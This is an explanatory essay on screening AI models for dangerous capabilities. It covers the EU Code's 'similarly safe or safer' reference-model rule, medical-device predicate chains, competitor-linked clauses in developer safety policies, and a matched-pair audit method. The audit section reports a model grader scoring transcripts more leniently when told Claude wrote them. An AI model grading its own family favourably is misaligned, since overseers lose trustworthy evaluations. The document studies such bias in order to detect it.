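Equal scores are a poor reason to give two models the same verdict when one has open weights and the other runs only on its developer's servers, because anyone who downloads the open model can remove its safeguards. Good refusal scores might therefore justify clearing only the hosted model. If neither model had the dangerous capability, the safeguards would matter much less and the same verdict could be right.

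### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

European rules already use similarity to decide how much testing a model needs. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission describes its safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the text. For a given risk, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" on three conditions:

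1. The developer does "not reasonably foresee any materially different systemic risk scenario" for the new model.
2. On light-weight benchmarks, some general and some specific to the risk, its scores are "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference. The developer may disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that do not materially increase the risk.
3. There are "no known differences in the model's capabilities, propensities, and safety mitigations" that would foreseeably cause "a material increase in the systemic risk", and no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

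The reference model must have gone on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment. The developer must also have "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's characteristics and no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

A model that qualifies needs no independent external evaluation for that risk, and its developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to study the risk after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly report updates. The developer has to justify the claim of similarity in its report to the EU's AI Office. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

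Unlike the distance that Dwork and colleagues use, this relation works in one direction. Finding a stronger model acceptable can justify accepting a weaker one, but not the reverse. This makes sense for safety, because if one model's risk is acceptable, so is the risk of any less risky model.

Chance can still make an identical copy fail the benchmark condition. Suppose a developer compares two identical copies on five independent benchmarks and allows no margin of error. The new copy has an even chance of scoring higher than the reference on each benchmark, so all five of its scores would be no higher only about 3 percent of the time. With an allowance of two standard errors on each benchmark, the copy would qualify 89 percent of the time, but so would some models that are slightly more capable. The Code also calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover uncertainty, which would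 instead make the condition harder to meet. Running the benchmarks more times shrinks the random error and reduces this conflict.

Of the hard cases, the Code deals most clearly with further training, which it lists among the changes that may require an updated report. It also lists release strategy as a source of risk, so an open-weight model should not qualify merely by matching a hosted model's scores. Fable could arguably rely on Mythos, since it has the same weights and stricter safeguards. But only Mythos's users are vetted, so the developer would first have to rule out a materially different risk scenario.

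### Medical devices and their predecessors

Medical regulators have used a similar rule for decades. Under the 510(k) procedure, the US Food and Drug Administration clears a device if it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as its predicate. This is still the main route to the US market, according to *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026).

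*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* explains that equivalence supports only the conclusion that a device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate. This does not establish that the device is safe, because it may inherit a flaw from its predicate. By one estimate, about 4.3 percent of devices cite a predicate that its maker had to recall.

Small differences can also add up over a long chain of devices. If each device differs from its predicate by 2 percent on some measure, the twentieth in line could differ from the original by almost 40 percent. The original device may also have little evidence behind it. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each and found no public clinical data for any of them. One had been on sale since before 1976 and had 183 descendants.

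It is less clear how much harm this has done. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* reports that 80 of the 113 most serious US recalls between 2005 and 2009, or 71 percent, involved devices cleared through 510(k). But most devices take that route, so a large share of the recalls is to be expected. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* found that 12.6 percent of 510(k) devices had a recall within nine years, compared with 32.0 percent of those that went through the more demanding premarket approval. Premarket approval is meant for the riskiest devices, though, so the lower rate does not vindicate 510(k). A fair test would compare similar devices that took different routes.

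The EU Code seems to prevent long chains. A newer model can serve as a reference only after completing the full assessment, and a model that skipped parts because it was similar to another presumably hasn't done so. Models already on the market, which fall under an exception, are closer to the old surgical meshes because they never had to go through the Code's assessment.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

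Some developers' policies allow a competitor's release to change the verdict on a model that has not itself changed. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

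Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its earlier policy had committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with an appendix of commitments related to competitors. As worded in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), they cover three situations:

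- If Anthropic clearly leads in developing a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could automate AI research), it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction and delay as needed to do so.
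- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these commits Anthropic to a delay when close competitors have weak safeguards, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. The same model could therefore be delayed in one year and not in another.

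Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers pause while others do not, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the company is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else releases one first.

The disagreement is partly about which risk to compare. Suppose an unguarded model would help 100 attackers, and a second, identical model would help only 5 more who could not get the first. If each model is judged by the harm it adds, the first one released is 20 times as dangerous as the second, so two identical systems could get opposite verdicts because of their release dates. And if the first developer later withdrew its model, the second model would still help nearly all of the attackers. Added risk is a sensible measure when the earlier release is permanent,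 as with downloadable weights. The EU Code uses it this way, exempting a model from its security requirements if its capabilities are inferior to those of a model that anyone can download. A developer has a much weaker case for lowering its own safeguards when a competitor could still withdraw or fix its model.

### A matched-pair audit

An auditor can check whether a screen treats similar systems alike by giving it pairs of similar systems and comparing the verdicts.

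1. **Fix the relevant attributes.** Before seeing any verdicts, the auditor lists what may justify a difference, such as capability, safeguards, tools and intended users. This stops anyone from inventing an excuse afterwards. It cannot show that the list is right, which is a judgement about what the screen is for.
2. **Form matched pairs.** The closest match is one model submitted under two developers' names, which isolates the effect of the name. To study real differences between developers, the auditor has to pair different models, using evidence from outside the battery because matching on biased tests would hide the bias. An attribute missing from the list may still explain a gap.
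3. **Hide identity.** If a gap disappears when graders no longer know who built each system, the names probably caused it. Anthropic tested its own model as a grader by changing only the stated author of a transcript, and Mythos 5.1 was more lenient by 0.1 points out of 10 when told that the author was Claude. Such a test cannot detect a grader who recognises a family's style.
4. **Repeat the runs.** Running the same system again measures how often chance alone changes its verdict. Repeats with the same questions miss the luck involved in choosing the questions. On Terminal-Bench-Science, any given model solved two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80 percent or at most 20 percent of the time, so most of the uncertainty came from the choice of tasks. The auditor therefore needs some repeats with fresh questions, and should check that the provider has not changed the model between runs.
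5. **Compare disagreement with noise.** The auditor compares how often matched systems get different verdicts with how often a single system disagrees with itself. An excess means that the screen treats the two systems differently, but not that the difference is unfair.
6. **Trace the cause.** The auditor changes one thing at a time, such as the harness, the judge or the set of questions, and sees whether the gap closes. This can locate the source of a difference, though several causes may work together.

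The comparison with noise can miss a large bias. If two systems have chances of clearance a and b, they get different verdicts with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). If each system is screened twice, its two verdicts differ at an average rate of a(1 − a) + b(1 − b). The first rate exceeds the second by (a − b)². With chances of 80 and 40 percent, the rates are 56 and 40 percent, an excess of 16 points. With chances of 60 and 50 percent, the excess is only 1 point, which no realistic audit would detect.

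The direction of the disagreements is more informative than their number. Suppose an auditor tests 100 independent pairs, each with one system from family X and one from family Y, and 40 pairs get different verdicts. That number alone could be noise, but if the system from X passes in 30 of the 40, chance would produce an imbalance at least that large only about 0.2 percent of the time. The result would show that the screen favours X among these pairs, but not by how much for any one system, since estimating one system's chance of passing to within 10 percentage points can take about 100 runs of the whole battery.

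Reading the failed attempts often helps to find the cause. When Anthropic reviewed Fable's failures on DeepSWE, a coding test, it found that some hidden checks were written for one particular solution and rejected equally valid ones. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, so an auditor would want independent programmers to grade the rejected solutions alongside solutions from the matched system that passed, without knowing which model wrote each one.
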